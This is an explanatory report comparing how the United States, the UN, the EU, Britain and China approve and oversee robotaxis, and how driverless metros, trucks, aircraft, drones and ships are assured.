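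Until 2026, a company needed no state permit to run a driverless service in Texas. State law also barred cities from regulating the cars. Senate Bill 2807, a 2025 law, created a licensing system run by the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) connects the new rules to cases of robotaxis blocking emergency crews.

| | California | Texas |
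|---|---|---|
| Permission | Separate permits for driving and for carrying paying passengers | One authorisation for commercial driverless service |
| Traffic violations | Police can send the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must pass to the DMV | The company certifies that its cars can obey traffic law |
| Emergency crews | A dedicated phone line, two-way voice contact with the car, and orders to keep cars out of an area | A plan telling crews how to deal with the cars |
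| Enforcement | The DMV can suspend a permit or restrict part of the ODD | The state can suspend, restrict or cancel the authorisation if the cars endanger the public |

California's rules on notices and emergency crews come from a 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, that took effect in July 2026. The DMV adopted regulations in 2026 that also cover remote staff. Before then, police had no driver to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. The new notice gives the DMV a record of the violation, which could help it spot a pattern that federal crash reports would miss.

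The law also requires a company to direct its cars away from an area within two minutes of a request from emergency officials. That should help at a fire or crime scene if the cars can still move, but it would have helped less with the Waymo cars stuck after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks.

Texas relies mostly on the company's own statements. The applicant certifies that its cars meet federal standards and can obey traffic law, record data and reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. The federal government also relies on self-certification, so a robotaxi can start operating in Texas without any official having tested how it drives. If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab doesn't meet federal standards, Tesla's certification to Texas would also be wrong.

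In November, California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways within two days of the US 101 incident but let it keep serving city streets, where its record is much better. The power to restrict only part of a service is valuable because a regulator that can only suspend the whole service may hesitate to remove cars that are working well. If Congress overrides state rules without giving NHTSA a similar power, nobody may be able to respond this quickly.

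### Fast deployment and late evidence

Companies object to meeting different rules in each state and, like NHTSA, want a single national standard. Waymo already operates in many states, and a car's safety doesn't change when it crosses a state line. If a federal official had to approve every software release in advance, repairs could take months, although a law could let companies install urgent fixes first and submit the evidence later.

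The light federal rules also let Waymo collect the evidence that now supports its safety claims. Few regulators would have approved a large fleet based on simulations alone, and without a fleet Waymo couldn't have shown that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers. But the same rules would apply to a company whose cars were much less safe.

Cities deal with many of the consequences when robotaxis fail but have little power over the companies. Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. In July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews and intersections, according to *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026). San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, joined Mullin in support, even though he had earlier welcomed Waymo onto the city's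 car-free Market Street. Morrison has also told companies that interference with emergency crews is "not acceptable".

Some safety advocates are more concerned about the data. In a June letter about Tesla's claims for its driver-assistance software, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the safety data that NHTSA collects. One gap is the missing mileage figures. Suppose a new company runs 50 robotaxis, each driving 4,000 miles a month, and its fleet has injury crashes at twice the human rate. After six months the fleet would have driven 1.2 million miles and had about nine injury crashes, while human drivers would have had between four and five over the same distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have nine or more only about 4% of the time, so nine crashes would be a strong warning.

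NHTSA would have the nine crash reports but not the mileage it needs to decide which companies to investigate. A monthly mileage total from each company, split by city and by whether a human driver was on board, would solve this problem without requiring federal approval of any car.

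## How do the UN, Europe, the UK and China approve driverless cars?

Most large car markets outside the United States use type approval, in which a public authority examines a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. *Compliance Evidence in the Automotive Supply Chain* (2026) explains that type approval depends mainly on tests, inspections and documents from before the sale, while American self-certification depends mainly on reports from after it.

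The authority approves the type of car instead of inspecting every one, and checks that the manufacturer has arrangements to keep building cars that match. This works well for a headlamp but is harder for a robotaxi, whose driving software may change many times a year. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) argues that one-time approval is poorly suited to such systems.

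Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept each other's approvals. Until 2026, no such regulation covered cars that do all their own driving on ordinary streets. Manufacturers feared that countries would block vehicles developed for other markets, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

### Two versions of the same rules

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that sets vehicle standards, adopted UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation (GTR). The two have largely the same technical content but different legal effects, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

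| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1958 | 1998 |
| Main users | The EU, Japan, South Korea and others with type approval | A broader group that includes the United States, China and Canada |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which accept each other's approvals | A template that binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it |
| Who reviews the safety case | A type approval authority | An assessor that each country designates |
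| Start | Late January 2027 at the earliest | Each country decides |

On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified governments that they have six months to object to Regulation 185. It takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. A country can accept the regulation but choose not to apply it from that date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month.

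Governments have fewer obligations under the GTR. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the GTR, or to explain in writing why it can't. The June vote therefore created no new duties for Waymo or Tesla in the United States.

Both instruments apply to robotaxis and to Level 3 systems, which may hand control back to a person. Regulation 185 covers vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy trucks, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making.

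### A competent and careful driver

The automated driving system (ADS) must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than matching the average driver, but the rules don't express it as a crash rate, so each manufacturer has to explain what it means.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the UK's proposed guidance on how to do this. A manufacturer could compare its system with a modelled driver, as Waymo does, or with a description of how a careful driver behaves. It should also allow for national differences. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later version adds that no approach is presumed better.

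The choice of comparison driver can decide whether a system passes. In the Santa Monica crash, the Waymo car did better than Waymo's modelled driver, but it could have failed a behavioural standard that required drivers to slow down beside a school queue. Manufacturers are unlikely to choose a comparison that their system fails, so an approval authority should ask what the careful driver in the manufacturer's comparison does before a hazard appears.

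The ADS also needs a strategy for detecting and following instructions from police and other road-safety agents. Draft guidance collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists instructions such as "pull over", "avoid specific road" and "not overtake", given by lights, sirens, speech or signs. California's highway patrol was trying to tell a Waymo car not to overtake by weaving across Interstate 280. The manufacturer may also rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car, so a car could meet the requirement without being able to read a hand signal itself.

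The rules also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under the draft guidance, this doesn't include ordinary interactions, such as merging from a ramp when other drivers have to adjust their speed.

### What the manufacturer has to show

The first requirement is a safety management system, the company's arrangements for finding and controlling risks from design until the last car is retired. The authority audits this system. Under the draft guidance, auditors verify that the safety policy covers principles, risks, organisational structure, evidence of commitment and ways to involve staff. They also check whether the people who make safety decisions have suitable qualifications and experience.

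Such an audit can reveal that nobody is responsible for a hazard, but it is less likely to reveal how managers will behave under pressure, which was Cruise's problem in October 2023. One proposed edit to the guidance would make the audit a little easier to pass. It replaces the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training with a sentence about whether training plans exist and are maintained.

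The manufacturer then submits a safety case, whose claims and evidence must cover normal driving, critical situations and failures. An assessor can judge whether the tests cover enough by looking at the operating environment, the driving skills involved, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. According to the draft guidance, none of these is sufficient alone. For example, a company could test every type of junction in a city but never one with a police officer standing in it.

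Evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that each test environment is credible. The guidance recommends ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard for laboratory competence, but doesn't require accreditation. Tests with passengers and other users should also include people other than the company's own engineers, who know what the car is likely to do.

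### Recording and reporting

Each vehicle must carry a data storage system for automated driving. In May, drafters proposed final edits to the GTR, which specify that the system store camera images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

In Tempe, such images would have covered Elaine Herzberg's approach from the moment Uber's software detected her. In San Francisco, images centred on the moment the Cruise car first hit the woman would have shown most of the dragging but not the end. Investigators of either crash would also have needed the software's object list and planned paths.

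Proposed guidance says the stored data should be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard. This could make investigators less dependent on the car's manufacturer, if national law gives them access to the data.

After release, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. These include any failure of an ADS to reach a "mitigated risk condition" (the UN's term for roughly what the American companies call a minimal risk condition) when it needs to. According to an SAE proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this item doesn't cover a car that reaches the condition but stops somewhere unsafe. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. A robotaxi's stop in a freeway lane could therefore count as a successful fallback, unless it led to a crash or another reportable event.

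### Why there are few fixed tests

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told governments in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) likewise contrasts the safety case with a single "bright-line" measure of performance.

An older UN regulation illustrates what a fixed test can do. Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, mainly for motorways. When a slower vehicle cuts in at a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible long enough, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is greater than:

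**v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds**

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second. Braking at 6 m/s² brings the closing speed to zero while the gap shrinks by v²/12 metres. Without braking, the gap would shrink by that much in v/12 seconds. The other 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes take full effect. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A manufacturer can check on a test track whether its car complies.

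But a city has too many kinds of traffic conflict to write a formula for each, and many of the failures on American streets involved no collision. A formula for cut-ins wouldn't have revealed that a car had started to act as if it were blocking a stopped school bus. A list of tests that suited a slow shuttle in Hamburg might also be useless for a robotaxi on a Tokyo expressway.

Manufacturers can also design for a known test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars whose software detected the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it.

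These are good reasons to go beyond fixed tests, but weaker reasons to have so few of them. An authority could require a car to pass a basic set of tests, such as staying behind a school bus with its signals on, and still demand a safety case for everything else. Otherwise a company's ability to argue well may count for too much. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, AAMVA (2026), supported the emphasis on performance over prescriptive rules. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, called the rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

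### What an assessor needs to challenge a safety case

An assessor who sees only the manufacturer's best evidence can check whether the argument is consistent but is unlikely to discover if it is wrong. The draft guidance also lets assessors run confirmatory tests, with scenarios based on the system's description, its safety claims and its operational design domain (ODD). They can test the car inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, because a car may not detect that it has left.

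If the ADS is in a collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the ADS contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must show before approval how it has dealt with the cause. This comes closer to examining system intent than counting collisions does.

A few confirmatory tests can easily miss rare faults. If a car fails in 1% of scenes with emergency vehicles, an assessor who picks 50 such scenes at random has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure. An assessor who knows where the software struggled during development can pick scenes that are much more likely to reveal faults. To do this, the assessor needs access to failed simulations, cases where test drivers took over, and scenarios that the company left out, as well as the results in the safety case.

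Confirmatory tests may also be virtual. An assessor who uses the manufacturer's own simulator should repeat some of the scenarios on a track, in case the simulator is wrong.

Assessors need expertise too. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a provision on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. The UK replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. This avoids repeating the assessment in every country, but one lenient or inexperienced authority could approve a weak safety case for all of them. The drafting group has listed mutual recognition as a topic to revisit.

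The guidance isn't final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date, at least about six weeks after Regulation 185 could take effect. Until the guidance is adopted, authorities will have to use a draft to interpret terms such as "competent and careful".

The drafters also left remote assistance for later, although a remote agent's wrong answer sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. In October, the European Commission suggested adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Such a plan would have been useful in San Francisco's blackout and in Wuhan. A request summarised by GlobalAutoRegs sets a January 2029 deadline for final drafts of the next amendments, although some changes could come sooner.

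### The European Union's small series

The EU had rules for approving fully automated vehicles before the UN did. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get type approval for these vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which already required a safety management system, scenario tests and reports from vehicles in use. Member states still control where the vehicles may drive and how local transport services operate.

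The approval limits registrations to 1,500 a year for each vehicle type across the EU. At that rate, Waymo would need three years to register a fleet of one type as large as its current American fleet. The cap limits the harm from a mistaken approval but also slows the collection of evidence from real traffic.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to lift the cap for one use, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and later returns to its driver. These cars may not exceed 30 km/h while parking themselves. They must avoid every collision with anyone or anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path, which is close to an absolute standard. The approval authority decides the exact pass/fail criteria.

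The tests include placing an object behind a curve, in a parking space and at the top and bottom of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies the object's size, which matches the smallest road user that the system "is able to detect and react to". The test can therefore confirm that the system handles an object of that size, but not that the size is small enough for a car park, where a toddler might sit down behind a car. The authority can ask for additional scenarios and probably should here.

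The Commission described parking as the first step in relaxing the cap more widely. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its type approval system soon after adoption, which would give robotaxi companies an approval route that other countries also recognise.

In Germany, where Waymo plans to operate in Munich, a 2021 law requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated system and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. The supervisor is responsible for responding to the vehicle but doesn't have to watch it all the time. State authorities also have to approve the area where the vehicle will operate.

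### Britain separates the driver's duties

Regulation 185 will probably supply many of the technical requirements for approval in Britain, but under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 the transport secretary must separately decide whether to authorise a vehicle as self-driving (Gardner, 2026, *UN Automated Driving Regulation*). To qualify, the vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a person watching the road in case they need to step in.

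A statement of safety principles will guide these decisions. The Act requires the principles to aim for authorised vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety in Great Britain than there would be without those vehicles. The second aim is broader, because a fleet of robotaxis could meet the first but still increase injuries if it drew passengers off trains and added a lot of traffic.

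The Act divides up the duties of a human driver:

| Who | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, usually the developer or manufacturer | The way the vehicle drives |
| Licensed operator, for trips with nobody in charge on board | Overseeing the journey and responding to problems |
| User-in-charge, a person on board who could take over | Taking over when properly asked, and duties such as insurance |

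If an authorised car ran a red light while driving itself, a user-in-charge would generally be immune from prosecution, and the regulator would pursue the authorised entity. If the car hurt somebody, the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 would make the insurer pay the victim first, without the victim having to prove what a neural network had done wrong. The insurer could then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

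The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold information it must disclose. If Cruise had been operating in Britain under the Act and had left the dragging out of a required report, it could have faced prosecution as well as the loss of its permits. Dedicated inspectors will investigate incidents to find their causes rather than to assign blame, much as air accident investigators do.

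Most of this system isn't running yet. In July 2026, Gardner wrote that the government still had to develop secondary legislation on authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring. In 2025, the government had announced that it would bring forward small taxi and bus services without safety drivers to spring 2026, with the full system planned for the second half of 2027. These pilots use a separate permit, and a taxi-like service needs the consent of the local licensing authority. Transport for London can therefore block such a service in London, a power that no city in Texas has.

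### China adds detail to the UN template

China helped draft the GTR, and its mandatory national rules for automated driving build on the same text. In January, its delegate told the other governments that these rules contained additional and more detailed provisions to fit China's regulatory system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

China's recommended national standard GB/T 41798, from 2022, already sets out fixed track tests for automated driving, such as responding to traffic lights and to pedestrians crossing the road. Their advantage is that different companies' cars face the same situations. But passing them is weak evidence about the risk of a fleet-wide failure like the one in Wuhan.

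China also separates approval of a vehicle model from permission to run a service. In December 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology approved its first two Level 3 models, for congested or fast roads in parts of Chongqing and Beijing. Robotaxi companies need city permits, and cities have written some of their own rules. In Shenzhen, for instance, the owner or manager of a car with no driver on board is responsible for traffic violations and for crashes that are the car's fault. If a defect caused the crash, the owner can then claim against the manufacturer.

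### Who decides and who is responsible

The table compares the arrangements for a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. The British column describes the full system under the 2024 Act.

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges before release? | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle; some states also require a permit | A national type approval authority; member states control use on their roads | The transport secretary authorises the vehicle and the regulator licenses the operator | The industry ministry for vehicle models; cities for robotaxi services |
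| On what evidence? | Equipment standards, with nothing federal on how the car drives; state requirements vary | Audit of the safety management system, documents, and scenario tests | Technical approval, plus an assessment guided by the safety principles | Technical requirements, track tests and supervised road trials |
| Who is legally responsible while the car drives itself? | State law decides, usually with the company answering for its car | National law decides; in Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable for harm even without fault | The authorised entity for the driving and the operator for its own duties; the insurer pays victims first | Local rules vary; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager |
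| What must the company report afterwards? | Specified crashes, but not mileage or most traffic violations | Safety-relevant events in service | Information that the authorisation and operator licence require, with details still to come | Serious crashes, with further duties under local permits |
| Who can stop the service? | NHTSA through its defect powers; states such as California and Texas through permits | The approval authority for the vehicle type; national or local authorities for the service | The transport secretary, who can suspend or withdraw the authorisation | The ministry or city that gave permission |

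## How are driverless trucks, trains, aircraft and ships assured?

An authority that approves a robotaxi has to judge how it will behave around people whose actions nobody controls. Other driverless transport avoids part of this problem by limiting where the vehicle goes, what its software decides, or when it runs without a person in charge.

| System | What the software decides | What the setting mostly rules out | Who approves it | Who can intervene |
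|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Speed, braking, doors | Steering, crossing traffic, people on the track | The state, after an independent review | Control-room staff; passengers, with an alarm |
| Highway truck | All driving on chosen routes | Pedestrians, junctions, oncoming traffic | The manufacturer certifies the truck; some states require a permit | Remote staff, usually only with advice |
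| Emergency landing system | Airport, route, descent, landing | Nearby aircraft, once controllers move them | An aviation authority, for each aircraft model | A pilot, who can switch it off |
| Delivery drone | Flight path, whether the drop point is clear | Road traffic, most crewed aircraft | An aviation authority, for the operator as well as the drone | A remote pilot, who may supervise several drones |
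| Partly autonomous ship | Course and speed | Close traffic, while on the open ocean | The country where the ship is registered | The master, on board or ashore |

### A metro with a proved core

Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since October 1998. No other traffic crosses its track, and doors along the platform edge keep passengers off it. The safety software has to keep trains apart, hold them to a safe speed and open the doors only when a train has stopped in the right place. It doesn't need to steer or predict what pedestrians will do.

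This task is narrow enough to describe in mathematics. Engineers wrote the safety-critical software using the B method, which *Programming in B* (Leuschel, 2024) describes as rooted in logic, set theory and arithmetic. *Météor* (Behm, Benoit and colleagues, 1999) presents the project as a successful large-scale use of the method.

In a simplified example, a line is divided into sections, and the safety rule is that no section ever holds two trains. The engineers define an operation, "admit a train", that the software may carry out only if the section is empty. They have to prove that if the rule holds before the operation, it still holds afterwards. If they prove this for every operation, and the rule holds when the line opens in the morning, then it holds after any number of train movements.

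The engineers then turn this abstract description, step by step, into something closer to ordinary code. At each step they prove that the new version does nothing the previous version ruled out.

For line 14, 110,000 lines of B became 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020) reports that nobody found a bug in testing or in service after the proof was complete. A later project required 23,000 proofs. Software found 83% of them automatically, and people had to guide it through the other 3,900 or so.

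The claim that the software has been bug-free comes from people close to the method, so it deserves some caution. *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), by CLEARSY, which sells the proof tool, quotes a manager at the line's operator who called the software "almost perfect the first time" in 1998. Still, metro suppliers kept using the method. Leuschel reports that Siemens adapted the line 14 product for many other lines, and that around 100 metro lines use an Alstom system whose code is generated with B.

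The proof establishes only that the code does what its specification requires. The specification itself might be wrong, the brakes might not deliver the force it assumes, or the sensors might not report the train's true position. The operator's slides, which Atelier B (2001) published, limit the method to code that runs in sequence without interruption, and exclude timing and the basic software underneath. Engineers had to cover those parts in other ways, for example with a processor that checks its own calculations for hardware errors.

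Railways can also use very cautious assumptions. Signalling has traditionally assumed that the train ahead could stop instantly, so the train behind always keeps its full stopping distance. For cars, the same assumption would increase the safe gap in the earlier Responsibility-Sensitive Safety example from 27.8 to 41.9 metres, and in city traffic other drivers would keep pulling into it.

Some driverless lines, such as Vancouver's SkyTrain, have no platform doors and rely on sensors to detect anyone on the track. These trains can follow a simple rule of stopping for any large object, without identifying it. A similar rule would be impractical for a robotaxi on a shopping street, because it would keep stopping for objects near its path.

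### Trucks have a simpler road and a harder stop

Aurora, the largest developer of driverless trucks in the United States, hauls freight on highways in the South-West. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, notes that the job looks straightforward to automate because it is mostly highway driving on a known route, yet driverless trucking has seemed close to widespread use for years.

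One difficulty for driverless trucks is their long stopping distance. A federal standard allows a typical loaded truck 250 feet (76 metres) to stop from 60 mph, about twice what many cars need. Half a second of response time adds another 13 metres. If a wet road halved the braking force, the truck would need about 165 metres in total, so its software has to recognise a stopped vehicle or a closed lane from much further away than a robotaxi does on a city street. Waymo's trouble with cones on freeways suggests that such recognition is hard even for a company with a very good record in cities.

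There is also little evidence from driving. Aurora's autonomous trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, according to Paxton. Even if nobody had died in that distance, the upper limit on their death rate under the 3/n rule would be about one per 147,000 miles, hundreds of times the rate for human truck drivers.

Trucks depend heavily on safety cases. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported in September that Kodiak, a driverless truck developer, had completed 93% of its safety case for driverless long-haul trips and expected to launch by the end of the year. The percentage is a poor measure of how close the trucks are to being safe enough, because a developer can finish the easy claims first.

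More companies are entering the market. In October, Volvo and its partners launched a service in Texas (FleetOwner, *Autonomous notes*, 2026). The factory that fits Aurora's system is meant to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026). The federal government has plans for driverless-truck rules and for freight corridors across state lines (Lockridge, *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*, 2026).

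### Who puts out the warning triangles?

A driverless truck that breaks down can reach a minimal risk condition on the shoulder and still be a serious hazard to traffic behind it, because it has nobody to set out warning devices. American rules require the driver to put out three reflective triangles, or at least six flares, within ten minutes. On a divided highway, the furthest triangle stands about 200 feet behind the truck.

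In 2023, Aurora and Waymo, which was then also developing trucks, asked to use flashing amber lights on the cab instead of warning triangles. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, could agree only if the lights were likely to be at least as safe as triangles. It refused in December 2024, and its *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) critiques the companies' evidence in unusual detail.

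Waymo had sponsored a test-track study with 48 drivers. In daylight, all 12 drivers who met a truck with triangles just after a curve noticed it, but only 9 of the 12 who met one with beacons did. FMCSA called this significantly worse. With so few drivers, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the two devices worked equally well, all three misses would still be in the beacon group about 11% of the time. But the companies had to show that beacons worked as well as triangles, and they couldn't do that with such an uncertain result.

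Aurora recorded how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted to a truck parked beside a Texas interstate. Slightly more of them responded to beacons than to triangles overall, but beacons did slightly worse in five of the eight combinations of road shape and lighting. The beacons were on for only about 64 minutes in total. Neither study included a truck with no warning device, so drivers may have been reacting to the truck itself.

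FMCSA also objected that people had switched on the lights in both studies. The companies had tested whether the lights worked as a warning, but not whether an automated truck would stop and turn them on. The application also asked to cover every driverless truck company in the country and "any configuration of similar effectiveness", which was too vague to enforce.

The position of the lights matters too. A cab is perhaps 60 feet ahead of the back of its trailer, so a beacon there is about 260 feet further from approaching traffic than the last triangle. A driver at 70 mph covers that distance in two and a half seconds. On a straight road, the beacon's brightness may more than make up for the extra distance, but round a bend or over a hill, the driver may not see it in time.

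Aurora sued over the refusal. According to Truck Drivers US, it planned to drop the case after FMCSA granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. In its *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc* (2025), FMCSA allowed beacons for three months and promised to renew the waiver unless Aurora broke the terms or a safety problem emerged.

FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) sets out Aurora's request for a five-year exemption and the results from the first three months. In that time, 34 Aurora trucks drove over 500,000 miles and used their beacons for a total of almost ten hours, with no faults and no collisions while stopped. (This mileage exceeds Paxton's total for a longer period, probably because Paxton's figure excludes trips with a person on board.) The results help to answer the objection that nobody had seen an automated truck operate the lights, but they provide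 almost no evidence about crash risk. Even if stopped trucks using beacons were hit once every 50 hours on average, there would still be an 82% chance of ten hours without a crash.

From 7 October 2026, an FMCSA exemption lets certain Level 4 autonomous trucks use beacons instead of warning triangles. Cruz (2026) describes the conditions in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. The beacons must meet a set brightness, have backup power and come on within five minutes. The trucks can't carry hazardous materials, and companies must report certain crashes within five days. Other companies with equivalent trucks can use the exemption if they notify the agency and show that they comply.

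*FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that driverless-truck companies welcomed the decision. But an association of independent truckers said the evidence didn't cover enough kinds of weather, light and road. The public comments that CDLLife collected included the point that triangles still work when a truck has lost all electrical power.

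The new conditions deal well with the vagueness of the first request, but Aurora's application supported its case on visibility with the same two 2022 studies that FMCSA had found inadequate. The beacons do spare people from walking along a highway at night with warning triangles, though this benefit is greatest for trucks with human drivers, which the exemption excludes. Aurora expects to have thousands of trucks within five years, so better evidence should arrive fairly soon, provided that companies report both the number of crashes and the hours the beacons were on.

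### Aircraft that land themselves

Garmin's Autoland, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 2020, takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can't fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself. It picks an airport after comparing runways, weather, terrain and fuel, announces its plans by radio, lands, and stops the engine on the runway. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

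Its first known use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a twin-engined King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The system switched on automatically. The two pilots were conscious but left it on, and it landed the plane safely near Denver.

Approval was easier because the system is meant for aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. Even if it failed in one landing out of a thousand, it would save nearly everyone on board those aircraft. The same failure rate would be far too high for an airliner, or for a robotaxi fleet that makes thousands of trips a day. The FAA also had to consider false activations, but a healthy pilot can cancel them.

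Airliners face a much stricter standard. By convention, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through flying alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, which 1,000 aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years to complete. Aviation authorities therefore rely on duplicated equipment and on close control of how engineers write software. For the most critical programs, engineers must trace the code back to written requirements and run tests that exercise every decision in it.

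Neural networks fit this approach badly. A network's code consists largely of the same arithmetic repeated, so processing a single picture can run nearly all of it. The network's behavior depends on millions of trained numbers, none of which corresponds to a written requirement.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance that puts much of the emphasis on data. Developers have to define the conditions in which a learned component will work and show that its training and test data cover them. The guidance covers systems that assist a person or work alongside one. A US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap from the same year distinguishes between AI that has finished learning before approval and AI that keeps learning in service. It favours starting with systems that have finished learning, in less critical jobs. Robotaxi companies have done roughly the opposite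 by giving learned networks the main driving task and updating them often.

### Delivery drones

American drone pilots normally have to keep their aircraft in sight. Delivery companies such as Alphabet's Wing have individual FAA approvals to fly drones out of sight, and in August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for such flights. Drones would stay below 400 feet, and operators would share their planned routes through automated services to keep drones clear of each other. Few crewed aircraft fly that low, and a small drone that crashes in an empty field does little harm.

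The failures of these other vehicles resemble those of robotaxis. In December 2024, two Amazon drones crashed within minutes of each other during tests in Oregon. Rain had disturbed their lidar readings, and the software registered a landing and stopped the propellers while the drones were still well above the ground. Switching off the motors is the safe response once a drone has landed. Like the Cruise car that pulled over with a woman underneath it, the drones responded sensibly to an event that hadn't happened.

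In October 2025, two more Amazon drones, flying one after the other, hit the same construction crane in Arizona. A crane can go up overnight in airspace that the map shows as empty, just as cones can appear on a freeway.

### Ships and the responsible master

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. Britain's maritime agency had worked on the code for eight years, according to TheSeaNation's *Global cooperation brings breakthrough on first international Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. On 1 July, the code entered what Ramidi's *The MASS Code* calls its first operational phase. The code is voluntary for now. According to The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026), the target for a binding version is 2032, and the code covers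 cargo ships, including how to fight fires with no crew aboard.

Like the UN's new rules for automated cars, the code sets goals and leaves designers to show how a ship will meet them. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, says the industry's attention has moved from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported ones that still rely on people. Kei works for ABS, a classification society (a body that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them).

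While drafting the code, governments agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in all modes of operation. The master may be ashore if the technology allows, but must have the means to intervene. Masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any moment.

This is more realistic at sea than on a street because a ship's master usually has time to respond, while Waymo's remote agents have only seconds. If two ships approach head-on at 14 knots each and the software raises an alarm when they are six nautical miles apart, the master has nearly 13 minutes before they meet. A large ship needs some of that time to turn or slow down, but the master still has enough left to study the situation.

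In a project announced in June 2026, ABS is working with a shipowner, a shipbuilder and a navigation company to study an ore carrier whose bridge could be left empty for part of a voyage. The ship's software would work alone only in low-risk conditions such as open ocean, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). The crew would stay on board, so this is close to Level 3 in a car, but with much longer to hand over control. The difficult part will probably be recognising in time that the conditions are about to end. ABS will also evaluate the concept's safety, so a review from outside the project would make the result more convincing.

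### What robotaxis can borrow

The metro fits the idea that assurance is strongest where the surroundings are restricted, the logic is fixed and a safe state is always near. The other cases suggest that the last condition should instead be that the vehicle can reliably reach a state that is safe in its surroundings before time runs out. A truck can nearly always stop within a few hundred feet, but it may then be in danger and a danger to others. A metro train stopped in a burning tunnel isn't safe either. An aircraft may be half an hour from a runway, but it carries spare systems and enough fuel to get there.

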